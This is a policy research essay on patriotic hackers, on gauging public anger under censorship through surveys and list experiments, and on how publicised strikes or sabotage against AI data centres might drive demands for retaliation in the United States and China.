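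The boldest claim was that a Pakistani cyberattack had shut down 70% of India's power grid. Indian officials denied it, and nobody reported blackouts on that scale. But a government with poor information could have believed such a claim during an exchange of missiles. Neither government is known to have escalated because of the volunteers, whose attacks were trivial compared with the air strikes.

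### The Iran war of 2026

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Radware counted 149 claimed attacks on 110 organisations in the first days of the war. Of the claimed attacks in the Middle East, 28% targeted Kuwait and 27% targeted Israel, although Kuwait had not attacked Iran. The groups included the pro-Russian NoName057(16). Pro-Israel hackers also claimed attacks.

Another security company, Sophos (2026), saw "a surge in hacktivist activity, but not an escalation in risk". Many groups exaggerated their results. FDD's *Iran’s Pro-Regime Hackers Cannot Back Up Their Claims of Successful Cyber Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, although FDD, a Washington think tank, favours a hard line on Iran and had little reason to play down the threat.

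The clearest case of serious damage came from a state front. In March, an attack on Stryker, an American medical equipment company, disrupted its manufacturing and shipping worldwide. Handala claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department said that Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the website the group had used, according to SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*.

A claim in June was more worrying because it concerned public safety. Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026) reported that hackers had taken credit for an outage of a platform that sends emergency alerts in major American cities. They then claimed to have hit the National Weather Service's website during a heatwave. Their claim alone doesn't prove that they caused the outage, but if they did, and if they were volunteers, they put lives at risk on their own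 initiative.

There is no sign that volunteer hackers caused the United States or Israel to escalate. Both were already bombing Iran, so the war is a poor test of how a government at peace would react to such hackers. The attacks of 2001 and 2007 are better tests. Governments stayed fairly calm after both, but the damage was small.

### Reining volunteers in

A government can prosecute its own patriotic hackers, but doing so may be unpopular, and foreign police can rarely reach them. In July 2025 police from a dozen countries disrupted NoName057(16)'s servers and issued arrest warrants, mostly for Russians. Eleven months later the group was offering volunteers cryptocurrency to attack European targets, according to *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

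A government that recruits volunteer hackers can command them and choose their targets, but it also becomes plainly responsible for what they do. *The IT Army Of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022) contrasts Ukraine's improvised force with Estonia's volunteer cyber unit, which is purely defensive. Ukraine's parliament has since given initial approval to a military cyber command that could include civilian reservists (Ukrinform, *Parliament approves creation of Ukraine’s military Cyber Forces*), but the bill later stalled (112.ua, *Ukraine’s Cyber Forces Bill Stalls in Parliament*).

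The easiest option for a government is to disapprove of the hackers publicly. This can calm foreign governments as well as the hackers, but it may look weak at home. It probably works best when hackers expect the police to follow up.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) set out eight rules for hackers, based on the laws of war. The rules forbid cyberattacks on civilian objects, on medical and humanitarian facilities, on things people need to survive, such as water supplies, and on things that could release dangerous forces, such as dams. Hackers must not use software that spreads and does damage indiscriminately, threaten violence to terrorise civilians, or incite others to break the law. When they attack a military target, they must do everything feasible to spare civilians. They must obey these rules even if the enemy doesn't, and revenge does not justify breaking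 them.

A government is legally responsible for volunteers who act on its instructions or under its control. It must not encourage violations, must take feasible steps to prevent them on its territory, and must prosecute war crimes.

The ICRC warns civilians that they may lose their protection from attack if they hack military targets, though it does not say that such hacking is illegal. Its rules cover only armed conflicts, so they would not have applied to the 2001 exchange or to Estonia. After a single act of sabotage between countries at peace, ordinary criminal law might be the main restraint on volunteers.

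### What better AI tools change

Volunteers have mostly been a nuisance, but a few have reached industrial equipment. The Canadian centre says that in October 2025 a pro-Russian hacker changed the water pressure in a Canadian town's supply, and another changed the temperature and humidity in a grain silo. The effects were minor. The centre warns that AI tools now let even unskilled attackers carry out more complex and disruptive attacks.

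In a more restrained assessment from mid-2026, SentinelOne describes AI as an "efficiency multiplier" for Iranian operators, who probably use it to speed up coding, translation and impersonation. This is consistent with the Canadian warning, because AI may mostly make professionals faster while giving amateurs new abilities. SentinelOne also stresses that the harm an unskilled intruder can do often depends on what the victim has left exposed to the internet. Both assessments may understate the danger because AI tools have improved quickly since they were written, though defenders have better tools too.

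The harm a volunteer group can do depends more on its most capable members than on its average one. If only one person in 10,000 could do serious harm, a group of 300,000 would contain 30 such people. Better AI could greatly raise that number, even if most volunteers still got bored within weeks. The limited harm volunteers have done so far is therefore weak evidence about what they would do in the next crisis.

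### Whether hacking lets off steam

Some analysts see little danger in patriotic hackers. The Atlantic Council, writing about the Israel–Iran war of 2025, repeats a description of hacktivism as "digital graffiti". If hacking does so little harm, it might help a leader who wants restraint, because angry citizens can feel that somebody has hit back. China's tolerance of hackers in 2001, when it was keeping students off the streets, would fit this explanation.

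Little direct evidence shows that hacking calms anyone but the hackers. Vu and colleagues found that no more than 22 people defaced Russian sites on any one day. Millions of others could at most get some satisfaction from the news. The hackers' boredom doesn't show that the public had calmed down, since Ukrainians were certainly still angry at Russia in April 2022.

Patriotic hackers could leave a leader worse off even if they do calm the public. Suppose, in the model of the leader's choice, that they remove a fifth of the anger after a fully public attack. The leader's loss from doing nothing then falls from 4 to 3.2. If the other side blames the government for the hacking and escalates, the leader loses 20, so a 4% chance of that cancels the benefit. A leader who stages a retaliation has already removed most of the anger, so the hackers reduce his loss by only 0.2, and a 1% chance of escalation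 cancels that.

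## Measuring public pressure under censorship

Patriotic hackers are a tiny share of any public, and most people who are furious after an attack do nothing that a foreigner can count. An attacker still needs to estimate how angry the public is, because that anger affects whether the government can safely hold back from retaliating. Public anger is hard to gauge in China and Russia. Foreign officials often start with social media, which is easy to read but probably the most misleading source.

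### Why online anger misleads

In China it is safer to post a hawkish comment than a dovish one. Dimitar Gueorguiev, a political scientist at Syracuse University, explains why in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*. Censors may remove an aggressive nationalist's post for being rude, but they are likely to see a call for engagement with foreigners as wrong in principle. Websites prefer hawkish material because it attracts readers without drawing the authorities' attention. The state also pays people to post in its favour, and in any country people with extreme views post more than moderates.

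Chinese officials cite public anger when they bargain. In 2017 Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project on land that China and Bhutan both claim. During the 72-day standoff the Chinese government issued more than 20 official statements, and state media warned that "the public's patience is running short", according to the Asia Society. Both armies then pulled back without a fight. In a 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, threatening editorials prompted many online calls for war. The Philippines soon returned to negotiations, and China ended up controlling the shoal.

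The Communist Party calls this practice "public opinion channelling", a term Hu Jintao introduced in 2008 that alludes to flood control. In this metaphor, the anger can be real even though officials decide when and where people express it.

### Deleted posts, leaked orders and state media

Researchers can work around censorship by studying what censors remove. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors deleted about 13% of the posts, mostly within a day.

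Censors deleted posts according to whether the subject might bring people together offline, and were no more likely to delete posts attacking the government than posts defending it. The share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during surges of online discussion about protests and similar events than at other times, but it hardly changed during surges about government policies or ordinary news.

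King and colleagues counted nationalism among the risky subjects if it had led to protests before. Censors might therefore delete a patriotic post about a foreign attack because it could start a protest, even though its writer supports the government. Foreigners would then see less anger than there is, whereas the bias Gueorguiev describes makes them see more.

Deletions may be better evidence of the government's intentions. In 2011 censors deleted far more posts about the South China Sea during a quarrel with Vietnam, then far fewer in the days before a surprise agreement on 25 June. King and colleagues suggest that the drop revealed the agreement in advance. But they found this pattern afterwards, in one of only three events they examined, and it would have been hard to interpret at the time. In 2001 American analysts took the deletion of calls for protest as a sign that Beijing wanted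 calm. An analyst who reasoned the same way in 2011 could easily have mistaken the drop in deletions for permission to protest, but calm followed.

The method also misses posts that people were too frightened to write and posts that platforms blocked before they appeared.

Leaked censorship orders are more direct evidence of what officials want. China Digital Times, a website based in California, has published many of the instructions that Chinese officials send to editors and internet companies. An order to play down a foreign insult strongly suggests that officials want calm. But outsiders can rarely confirm that an order is genuine, or tell whether it came from the central propaganda department or a nervous local office. Officials may also have issued orders that never leaked.

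State media output is the easiest of these to measure, but repetition inflates the totals. Gueorguiev notes that on official diplomacy Chinese outlets may use only the stories, headlines and quotations that the state news agency Xinhua has published. A hundred newspapers carrying the same warning may therefore reflect one decision. The loud campaign of 2017 ended in a withdrawal, so volume alone is weak evidence of whether force will follow.

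### Asking people who may be afraid to answer

Surveys reach people who never post online, but respondents may not say what they think. China Leadership Monitor points out that some Chinese respondents may also treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers, since schools examine students on Party ideology. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) describes a check that compares how often people skip questions about the regime with how often they skip harmless political ones. This can detect people who avoid sensitive questions, but not those who answer them falsely.

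A *list experiment* tries to make it safe for people to answer honestly by hiding each person's answer. For example, a researcher who wants to know how many people privately think their government should leave an attack unanswered could divide 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. People in the first group read four harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with a list that adds "The government should not retaliate". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, the difference of 0.5 implies that 50% hold that view. Nobody can tell whether a particular person holds it, unless that person agrees with every statement or with none.

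A list experiment gives a less precise estimate than a direct question. Suppose 1,000 people are split evenly into two groups and the estimate is 50%. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 38% to 62%. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points instead of 12, and a list experiment would need some 16,000 people to match that. Measuring a change is harder still. If a researcher ran one list experiment before an attack and another of the same size afterwards, the estimate would have to shift by about 18 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

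### Hidden opposition in China and Russia

For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick ran two online surveys in China in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. They presented the same statements both directly and in lists.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed according to the lists |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
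| The government works for the people | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is the best I can think of | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

The share who said fear kept them from protesting rose from 8% to nearly 40%. Carter and colleagues think true support may be even lower, because some people will have worried about surveillance even when answering a list question.

Other researchers have found much less concealment. Wenfang Tang found none in his list experiments in China, though Carter and colleagues object that he used statements an interviewer could check, such as attending a sports match every week. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang estimated that people overstate their trust in government by 5 to 14 points.

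Evidence from Russia raises the most serious doubt about the Chinese figures. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* describes list experiments that Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues began in January 2015. People who saw the names of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference put Putin's support at 81%, close to the 86% who said they supported him when asked directly.

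In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 84% of Russians surveyed said they supported Putin when asked directly. The estimate was only 63% when respondents were given a list of politicians and asked how many they supported, without saying which ones. This gap may overstate how many Russians hide their opposition, because the list method also lowered support for Fidel Castro, whom Russians have little reason to fear discussing, from 54% to 40%. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which researchers call *artificial deflation*. When the lists contained everyday statements instead of politicians, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin is probably about as popular as the polls suggest, although they can't rule out some concealment.

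Carter and colleagues also used lists of statements, and their average gap of 28.5 points is about the same as Castro's. Chinese respondents may count more carefully than Russian ones, and they answered online rather than to an interviewer. Still, much of the apparent fear in China could be undercounting. Testing a harmless name on the same Chinese lists would help show whether it is.

None of these experiments measured views on retaliation. A citizen who secretly dislikes Xi may still want him to hit back at a foreign attacker, and a sincere admirer may trust him to hold back.

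The wording of a survey question can affect the answers as much as fear does. In February 2026 the Levada Center found that 72% of Russians supported their army's actions in Ukraine, according to Russia Matters' *Levada Poll Shows Rising Support for Peace Talks, But Devil In Details* (2026). Bloomberg News' *Russian support for peace with Ukraine hits new high, poll shows* put support for peace talks at 67% and for continuing the war at 24%. Read separately, the two sets of figures could lead to opposite conclusions about whether Putin risked more by ending the war or by continuing it.

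### How hawkish the surveys are

In five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that internet users and elites were especially keen to rely on military strength. But when Gueorguiev polled internet users in April 2021 and again that autumn, they were more moderate than the Chinese internet suggests. Most described relations with the United States as competitive but manageable, and in the second poll a slight majority leaned towards cooperation.

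Weiss and Gueorguiev meant different things by "hawkish". Weiss asked about beliefs such as the value of military strength, while Gueorguiev asked about pessimism over cooperation. A person can hold the first view without the second, for example by wanting a larger navy while still expecting diplomacy to work.

More recent surveys seem to conflict on whether Chinese views of the United States are improving. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveyed 2,000 people in July and September 2025. Their average rating of the United States was 2.38 out of 5, up from 1.85 the year before. The Carter Center, a US nonprofit, ran surveys with Emory University that summer and again between late October and 1 January. *Threat and Opportunity*, its report on the results, found that warmth towards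 the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100 between the two surveys, while the share calling it a threat to China's security rose from 61% to 73%. Both findings could be right, since Tsinghua compared 2025 with 2024 and the Carter Center compared the summer of 2025 with the following months.

The Carter Center also asked about Taiwan. Its earlier poll with the Chicago Council left out the use of force because of "polling sensitivities", according to Brookings' *Chinese citizens' affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross-Strait conflict*. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* reports that the share who would rule out taking the island by force under any circumstances fell from 51% in the summer to 38% in the later survey. Yet only 32% supported a full-scale attack even if Taiwan declared independence, while 81% supported limited operations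 against its offshore islands. If people feel the same way about retaliation, a limited strike might satisfy most of them.

It is unclear why opinion on Taiwan hardened between the two surveys. A dispute with Japan over the island broke out during the later survey and may have contributed, but part of the change may not be real because the summer survey was a smaller pilot.

News coverage can quickly change survey answers. The Center for International Security and Strategy had some respondents read news reports about trade with the United States before they rated the United States out of 100. The average rating was 35 among people who had read a negative report, 41 among those who had read nothing and 48 among those who had read a positive report. A poll taken just after an attack would therefore partly measure what the government had allowed the news to report.

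### How foreigners read Chinese anger

Other governments act on what they believe about Chinese anger, whether or not they are right. In 2022 Andrew Chubb's experiment for the Asia Society report tested how people in 11 places around China, including India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia, interpret that anger. It drew 10,852 responses. Most respondents imagined a fatal collision between one of their government's ships and a Chinese one, while those in India and Kazakhstan imagined a border clash. In the scenario, both governments at first kept the crisis secret while China privately threatened force. Respondents then learned that Beijing had made the crisis public, and heard about either an official threat, a wave of online warmongering or street protests in China. They answered the same questions before and after this news.

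After the crisis became public, more respondents lowered their estimate of China's readiness to use force than raised it. But respondents generally thought economic punishment more likely and a Chinese retreat less likely. Street protests made them think China would not back down, as Weiss's signalling theory predicts, but did the least of the three signals to make them expect escalation. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seemed to see the protests as a safety valve for public anger. Vietnamese respondents, who also live under a Communist Party, tended to dismiss online anger as a bluff.

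Publicity also provoked slightly more people than it deterred. Nearly 20% became more favourable to sending military reinforcements, and 17% became less favourable. Every respondent heard some kind of news between the two rounds, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their answers without any news. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, and officials with access to intelligence might judge differently.

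Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, analysed 13,051 responses to the secret stage of the same scenario. People who felt cold towards China put the chance that it would use force at 68% on average, compared with 60–61% among everyone else. They also thought China less likely to back down (41%, compared with 55% among people who felt warmly towards it). People may think China more determined because they dislike it, or dislike it because it seems determined. Either way, Chubb and colleagues argue, a government that looks resolute may entrench opposition to compromise in the country it is trying to convince.

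### Signs of escalation and of calming

No single measure shows what a government will do, but several together may help. The cases in earlier sections suggest five things to watch.

| What to watch | A government preparing to escalate | A government calming its public |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Names a deadline, a target or a specific response | Warns of unspecified consequences |
| News of the harm | Publicises deaths and keeps repeating the details | Delays or withholds them, as China did after Galwan |
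| Calls for protest | Leaves them online and lets crowds gather | Deletes them and keeps students on campus |
| Ways out | Ignores apologies and makes demands the other side can't meet | Reports apologies and settles for less |
| Preparations | Moves forces, calls up reserves and brings citizens home | Keeps its forces at their usual readiness |

Preparations deserve the most weight because they require far more resources than statements do. But a government can prepare in secret, or move troops only to look serious.

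The dispute between China and Japan is a test case for these signs. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. China demanded that she retract the remark. Its consul general in Osaka posted a message that many Japanese read as a threat to behead her, and soon removed it. Beijing advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and halted imports of Japanese seafood. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said the public was so angry that no one would have bought the seafood anyway. In early December Japan accused Chinese fighters of aiming their radar at Japanese jets near Okinawa, and China accused the Japanese of harassing its training flights.

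In the first two months the signs were mixed. China's military threats were harsh, but they set no deadline and concerned what would happen if Japan intervened over Taiwan. The demand for a retraction left Takaichi no easy way out, which points towards escalation. The travel advice was ambiguous because it hurt Japan's tourist trade but was also what a government would do before a fight. The radar incident was dangerous, though China could stop such encounters whenever it liked. Together, the signs suggested a long quarrel with economic punishment and no plan for war, which is much like what Chubb's respondents tended to expect when China had made a crisis public.

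The dispute over Takaichi's remark was an easier case than an attack would be, because Beijing had no losses to hide or avenge. Furious posts about Japan were a poor guide to Beijing's plans. Tsinghua's survey respondents already liked Japan less than any other country before the dispute began, so many people would have been angry whatever the government wanted. The lack of mass protests was more informative. The Chinese authorities had allowed them in dozens of cities in 2012, after Japan nationalised three disputed islands, but nothing on that scale followed Takaichi's remark.

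## How a publicised strike on an AI project would play at home

A strike on an AI project would damage a building, whereas China's quarrel with Japan began with a remark in parliament. The nearest precedent for such a strike comes from the Persian Gulf.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the second day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two cloud data centres run by Amazon Web Services in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, nobody had used physical weapons against a public cloud before.

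Amazon said the strikes had damaged structures and cut off power, and that water from the fire suppression systems had done further damage (Fortune, 2026). AWS divides each region's computers among separate sites, called availability zones, so that a region can survive the loss of one. The UAE region lost two of its three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Several large banks, two payments firms and the delivery app Careem reported disruption. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that roughly 60 AWS services were affected. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that, six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

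Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to find out how data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. American forces do use AWS, and *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that they used Claude, an AI model that runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran. But RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites did any military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. Nothing indicates that Iran was trying to slow anyone's AI development.

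w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit one of its sites, then blamed drones the next day. The host governments were less open. Amnesty International reported that authorities in Kuwait, Bahrain, the UAE and Qatar had announced hundreds of arrests for offences such as filming attacks and sharing the footage. Semafor's *Gulf media crackdown sanitizes images of the war* describes governments trying to control the pictures coming out of a region known as a safe haven. When an Iranian strike reportedly damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain around the start of April, the interior ministry blamed "Iranian aggression" for a fire but did not name the company, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The Jerusalem Post reported that Dubai denied Iran's claim to have attacked an Oracle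 data centre there.

Syria also played down the attack on its reactor in 2007, but the Gulf rulers' motive was probably more commercial. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the UAE's residents and can't vote their rulers out, so the rulers may well have worried more about investors leaving than about public anger.

The American government did not treat the attacks on Amazon as a separate crisis. When Iran threatened American technology companies in the region from 1 April, the White House said its forces were ready to counter any attack, according to Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026). On 21 July Iran said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported no immediate comment from Washington, Bahrain or Amazon.

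Iran called its July attack on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant it was building at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). A data centre suits retaliation for show because it is expensive, belongs to a famous American company and has few people inside. A government may therefore attack data centres to satisfy its own citizens, whether or not it cares about AI.

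American opinion didn't visibly react to the strikes on Amazon's data centres. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews polls from the first two months of the war. Support for the war started between 40% and 50% and never rose in response to events. The review lists poll questions about military progress, negotiations, nuclear issues and the Strait of Hormuz, but none about attacks on data centres. Pollsters apparently didn't expect Americans to care much about those attacks.

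The Gulf strikes are a weak guide to an attack on the United States or China. The data centres were abroad, and most of the people who lost services were foreigners. Accounts of the damage describe fire, water and lost power but no deaths. The United States was already bombing Iran, so President Trump never had to decide whether the loss of a data centre justified using force. A peacetime attack on a laboratory in California would require him to make that decision.

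### What Americans think of data centres

Many Americans would not regret the loss of a data center. The table gives four polls from 2026, reported in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* and *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, and in Rogelberg's (2026) *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative*.

| Poll | Subject | Result |
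|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Building data centres in the respondent's community | 71% opposed |
| Heatmap Pro, early June | Data centres near the respondent's home | About 70% opposed |
| University of Pennsylvania, early August | New data centres in the respondent's area | 61% opposed, up 12 points since February–March |
| YouGov, August | Whether new data centres are good for the country | 24% good, 47% bad |

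The YouGov figures suggest that people dislike data centres in general, not only near their own homes. Rogelberg reports a Gallup poll in which majorities in both parties opposed data centre construction (75% of Democrats and about 63% of Republicans). Residents complain about electricity bills, water use and noise, and some resent the technology companies that profit.

The opposition has already affected policy. Some counties have temporarily banned new data centres, and bipartisan bills for statewide bans are advancing, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary halved the planned area of a 40,000-acre campus after protests.

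O'Leary and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum have blamed foreign propaganda, and O'Leary named China. Rogelberg found that neither man offered concrete evidence. Industry groups collected suspicious posts, but the accounts Axios listed were based in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and some of the posts repeated real news stories.

Better evidence came in August, when the social network X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese influence accounts. Of these, 200 were posting about AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. OpenAI had earlier disrupted two Chinese-linked networks that made content about AI's energy use and about tariffs, but Axios reports that their campaigns failed to catch on. Ben Green, who studies information policy at the University of Michigan, told Rogelberg that anyone who doubts the anger is real should attend a council meeting. China has probably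 tried to encourage the opposition, but there is little sign that this has had much effect.

The accusation could become more powerful after an attack, even if it is mostly wrong. A governor who had signed a ban on data centres might have to explain why China had wanted the same thing, and could answer by demanding a harsh response to China.

### An unwanted building or a national symbol

The polls suggest that Americans would not be very angry about such a strike. If people think a data centre raises their bills and enriches a billionaire, they may see its destruction as his shareholders' problem. A president who did little in response would then not lose much support, especially if nobody had died. The mild public reaction to the SolarWinds hack in 2020 supports this prediction.

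The opposite prediction is that after a foreign attack, people would judge the attack rather than the data centre. Pollsters have asked people whether they want a data centre nearby, but not whether they would accept China destroying one. Someone who has campaigned against an airport for years would still object if a foreign power bombed it. The Chinese balloon of 2023 damaged nothing, yet no member of the US House voted against condemning China.

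Ramsay and Gallagher cite two rally effects that followed attacks on Americans. President Carter's approval rose 26 points after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George W. Bush's rose 39 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both are uncertain parallels for a strike on a data centre. Nobody died in the seizure of the embassy, and few Americans can have had strong feelings about the building, but the Iranians held dozens of hostages for more than a year, which kept the crisis in the news. A wrecked data centre would not do that. The World Trade Center is an even less certain parallel because nearly 3,000 people died there. Many architecture critics disliked the towers when they opened, and they became a national symbol after 2001.

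Americans might still rally behind their government after a strike on an AI project, even though they did not in 2026, when the United States had attacked first. In a CNN poll taken as that war began, only 27% of Americans thought their government had tried hard enough at diplomacy. They would not have that doubt if China attacked an American data centre without warning.

Both predictions may be partly right. People could be angry about the attack but unwilling to risk much over it. A president would then find wide support for sanctions, expulsions or a cyberattack, and much less for bombing China.

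### What Chinese opinion suggests

AI seems to be more popular in China than in America. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. There is also evidence of national pride, which that question didn't measure. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, described DeepSeek's work as an achievement on the scale of national destiny.

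That pride is in a model and the people who built it. Few Chinese people could say where DeepSeek's computers are, so an attack on its staff or offices would probably cause more anger than one on a little-known data centre.

The Chinese state also owns more of its country's computing infrastructure than the US government does. China's three main state-controlled telecoms carriers run many of its data centres, although private companies such as Alibaba also have large ones. In 2022 the government approved a national plan to put more computing in western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu. A strike on a carrier's site there would destroy state property and part of a government programme, so Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the attack as a company's misfortune. But Beijing could order a state company to keep quiet about sabotage.

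The best available figures on what Chinese people might want in return come from a survey about trade. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports further answers from the centre's late 2025 survey, which questioned 2,506 adults. If the United States started a trade war, 62% wanted their government to retaliate even if this harmed China's own economy. The survey also asked about American limits on chip exports, which are designed partly to slow Chinese AI:

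| Preferred response to American chip controls | Share |
|---|---|
| Restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs | 40% |
| Invest more in China's own chip industry | 35% |
| Get round the controls through other countries | 21% |
| Negotiate with the United States | 4% |

The Carter Center sees the popularity of rare-earth limits as a sign of frustration with the United States. That is reasonable, but 56% chose investment or evasion, neither of which is mainly intended to hurt Americans. The 4% figure for negotiation also exaggerates hostility to talks. The shares add up to 100%, so the figure seems to include only people who preferred negotiation to every other option. In the same survey, 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade deal eventually.

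These answers are still discouraging for MAIM, which depends on the victim slowing down and negotiating. The Chinese respondents mostly wanted to retaliate economically or build more.

Support for an export ban may not predict support for military retaliation, however, because a ban kills nobody and carries little danger of nuclear war. People who accept slower growth for the sake of national pride might not accept a war, or they might become much angrier once people had been killed. The respondents had also just seen rare-earth limits win concessions in 2025, so they were endorsing a policy their government had already used successfully. Rare-earth limits would give Beijing a convenient response to sabotage, since they hurt the United States, require no military force and already have public support.

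### One strike, changed one condition at a time

The retaliation experiments described in earlier sections covered aircraft, oil tankers, military bases, power plants and trains. None covered an AI facility, so applying even their strong results to one involves some guesswork.

Suppose an American company is training its most advanced model at a data centre in Nevada, and saboteurs working for China stop the training run by wrecking the cooling plant. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Nobody dies, the news is public within a day, and the American government has clear proof that China was responsible.

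Many Americans would probably want some response, but only a minority would want air strikes. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, the teams that lost a drone did not recommend strikes. It is a guess that people would regard the loss of a data centre in the same way.

Each row of the table changes one condition and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Likely effect on demand for retaliation | Main support | Main guess |
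|---|---|---|---|
| The attack stays hidden | Almost no public demand | Syria's silence in 2007 | That a company could keep the secret |
| Ten people die | A large rise, including in support for force | The wargame and Tower 22 | That people would react to technicians' deaths as they do to soldiers' |
| The author is doubtful | A moderate fall | The oil tanker experiment | That Americans would suspect someone other than China |
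| Missiles replace sabotage | A rise, with less time to decide | The power plant survey | How people would react to missiles on American soil |

A stopped training run is easier to hide than the outages in the Gulf, because customers don't depend on a model still in training. But hundreds of employees might know about the attack. In 2023 the American securities regulator also began requiring listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks within four business days of judging them material, unless the attorney general allows a delay for national security. An attack in Nevada might therefore stay secret for days or weeks. Judging by Galwan, China could probably hide a damaged cooling plant for months.

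*No deaths or ten.* This step has the strongest evidence, since the wargame and Tower 22 both suggest that deaths increase demand for retaliation. The dead in Nevada would be civilians, but so was the contractor whose death started the crisis of 2019–20. It is much less certain that a president would act on that demand. The United States struck militias after both Tower 22 and the contractor's death, whereas China could strike back far harder.

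A suspect's denial calmed Americans in Bloch and McManus's oil tanker experiment, but not in Pischedda and Cheon's experiment, where the suspect was Russia, the closer match for China. Still, after an attack in Nevada, Americans could plausibly suspect domestic opponents of data centres rather than China. In April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that physical sabotage of data centres was the most frequent threat in its survey of anti-AI posts. Delaney writes that China itself might hire American criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections.

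Doubt about who was responsible could also increase the pressure to retaliate. If an American extremist started a fire, politicians who already blame China for the protests might blame it for the fire too. The president could then face demands to retaliate for an attack that China had not carried out.

In Kreps and Schneider's power plant survey, fewer Americans supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack than to an equally deadly conventional attack. Sabotage by people on the ground falls somewhere between the two, so we can only guess how much more public support for retaliation a missile strike would create than sabotage would.

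A missile would also change the other conditions, because nobody could hide it and few would doubt who had fired it. Delaney notes that China seems to have no way of launching its long-range missiles that would show Americans they carried no nuclear warheads. A president might have to decide how to respond before the missile landed, which would be too soon for public opinion to affect the decision.

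An angrier public is also harder to satisfy. In the model of the leader's choice, suppose the penalty for inaction, *C*, is 2 in the original scenario, 4 after ten deaths and 6 after a missile strike, with the other numbers unchanged. When *C* is 2, a staged response is better than full retaliation even if it removes none of the anger. To stay better, it must remove at least 37.5% of the anger when *C* is 4 and about 58% when *C* is 6. These numbers are invented, and they understate the harm of fighting a nuclear power. But they suggest that a president could satisfy the public with a symbolic reply more easily after sabotage than after a missile strike.

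If the United States attacked a Chinese AI project, publicity would probably be the most important condition. China's leaders could suppress news of sabotage and decide later whether to respond. They could not easily suppress news of a missile strike, because the US government might announce it, as Trump announced the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

### Whether remote sites would help

The evidence on deaths supports the MAIM proposal to build data centres far from cities. But the outages in the Gulf show that distance does not protect customers from losing service if a remote AI site also hosts their bank's systems.

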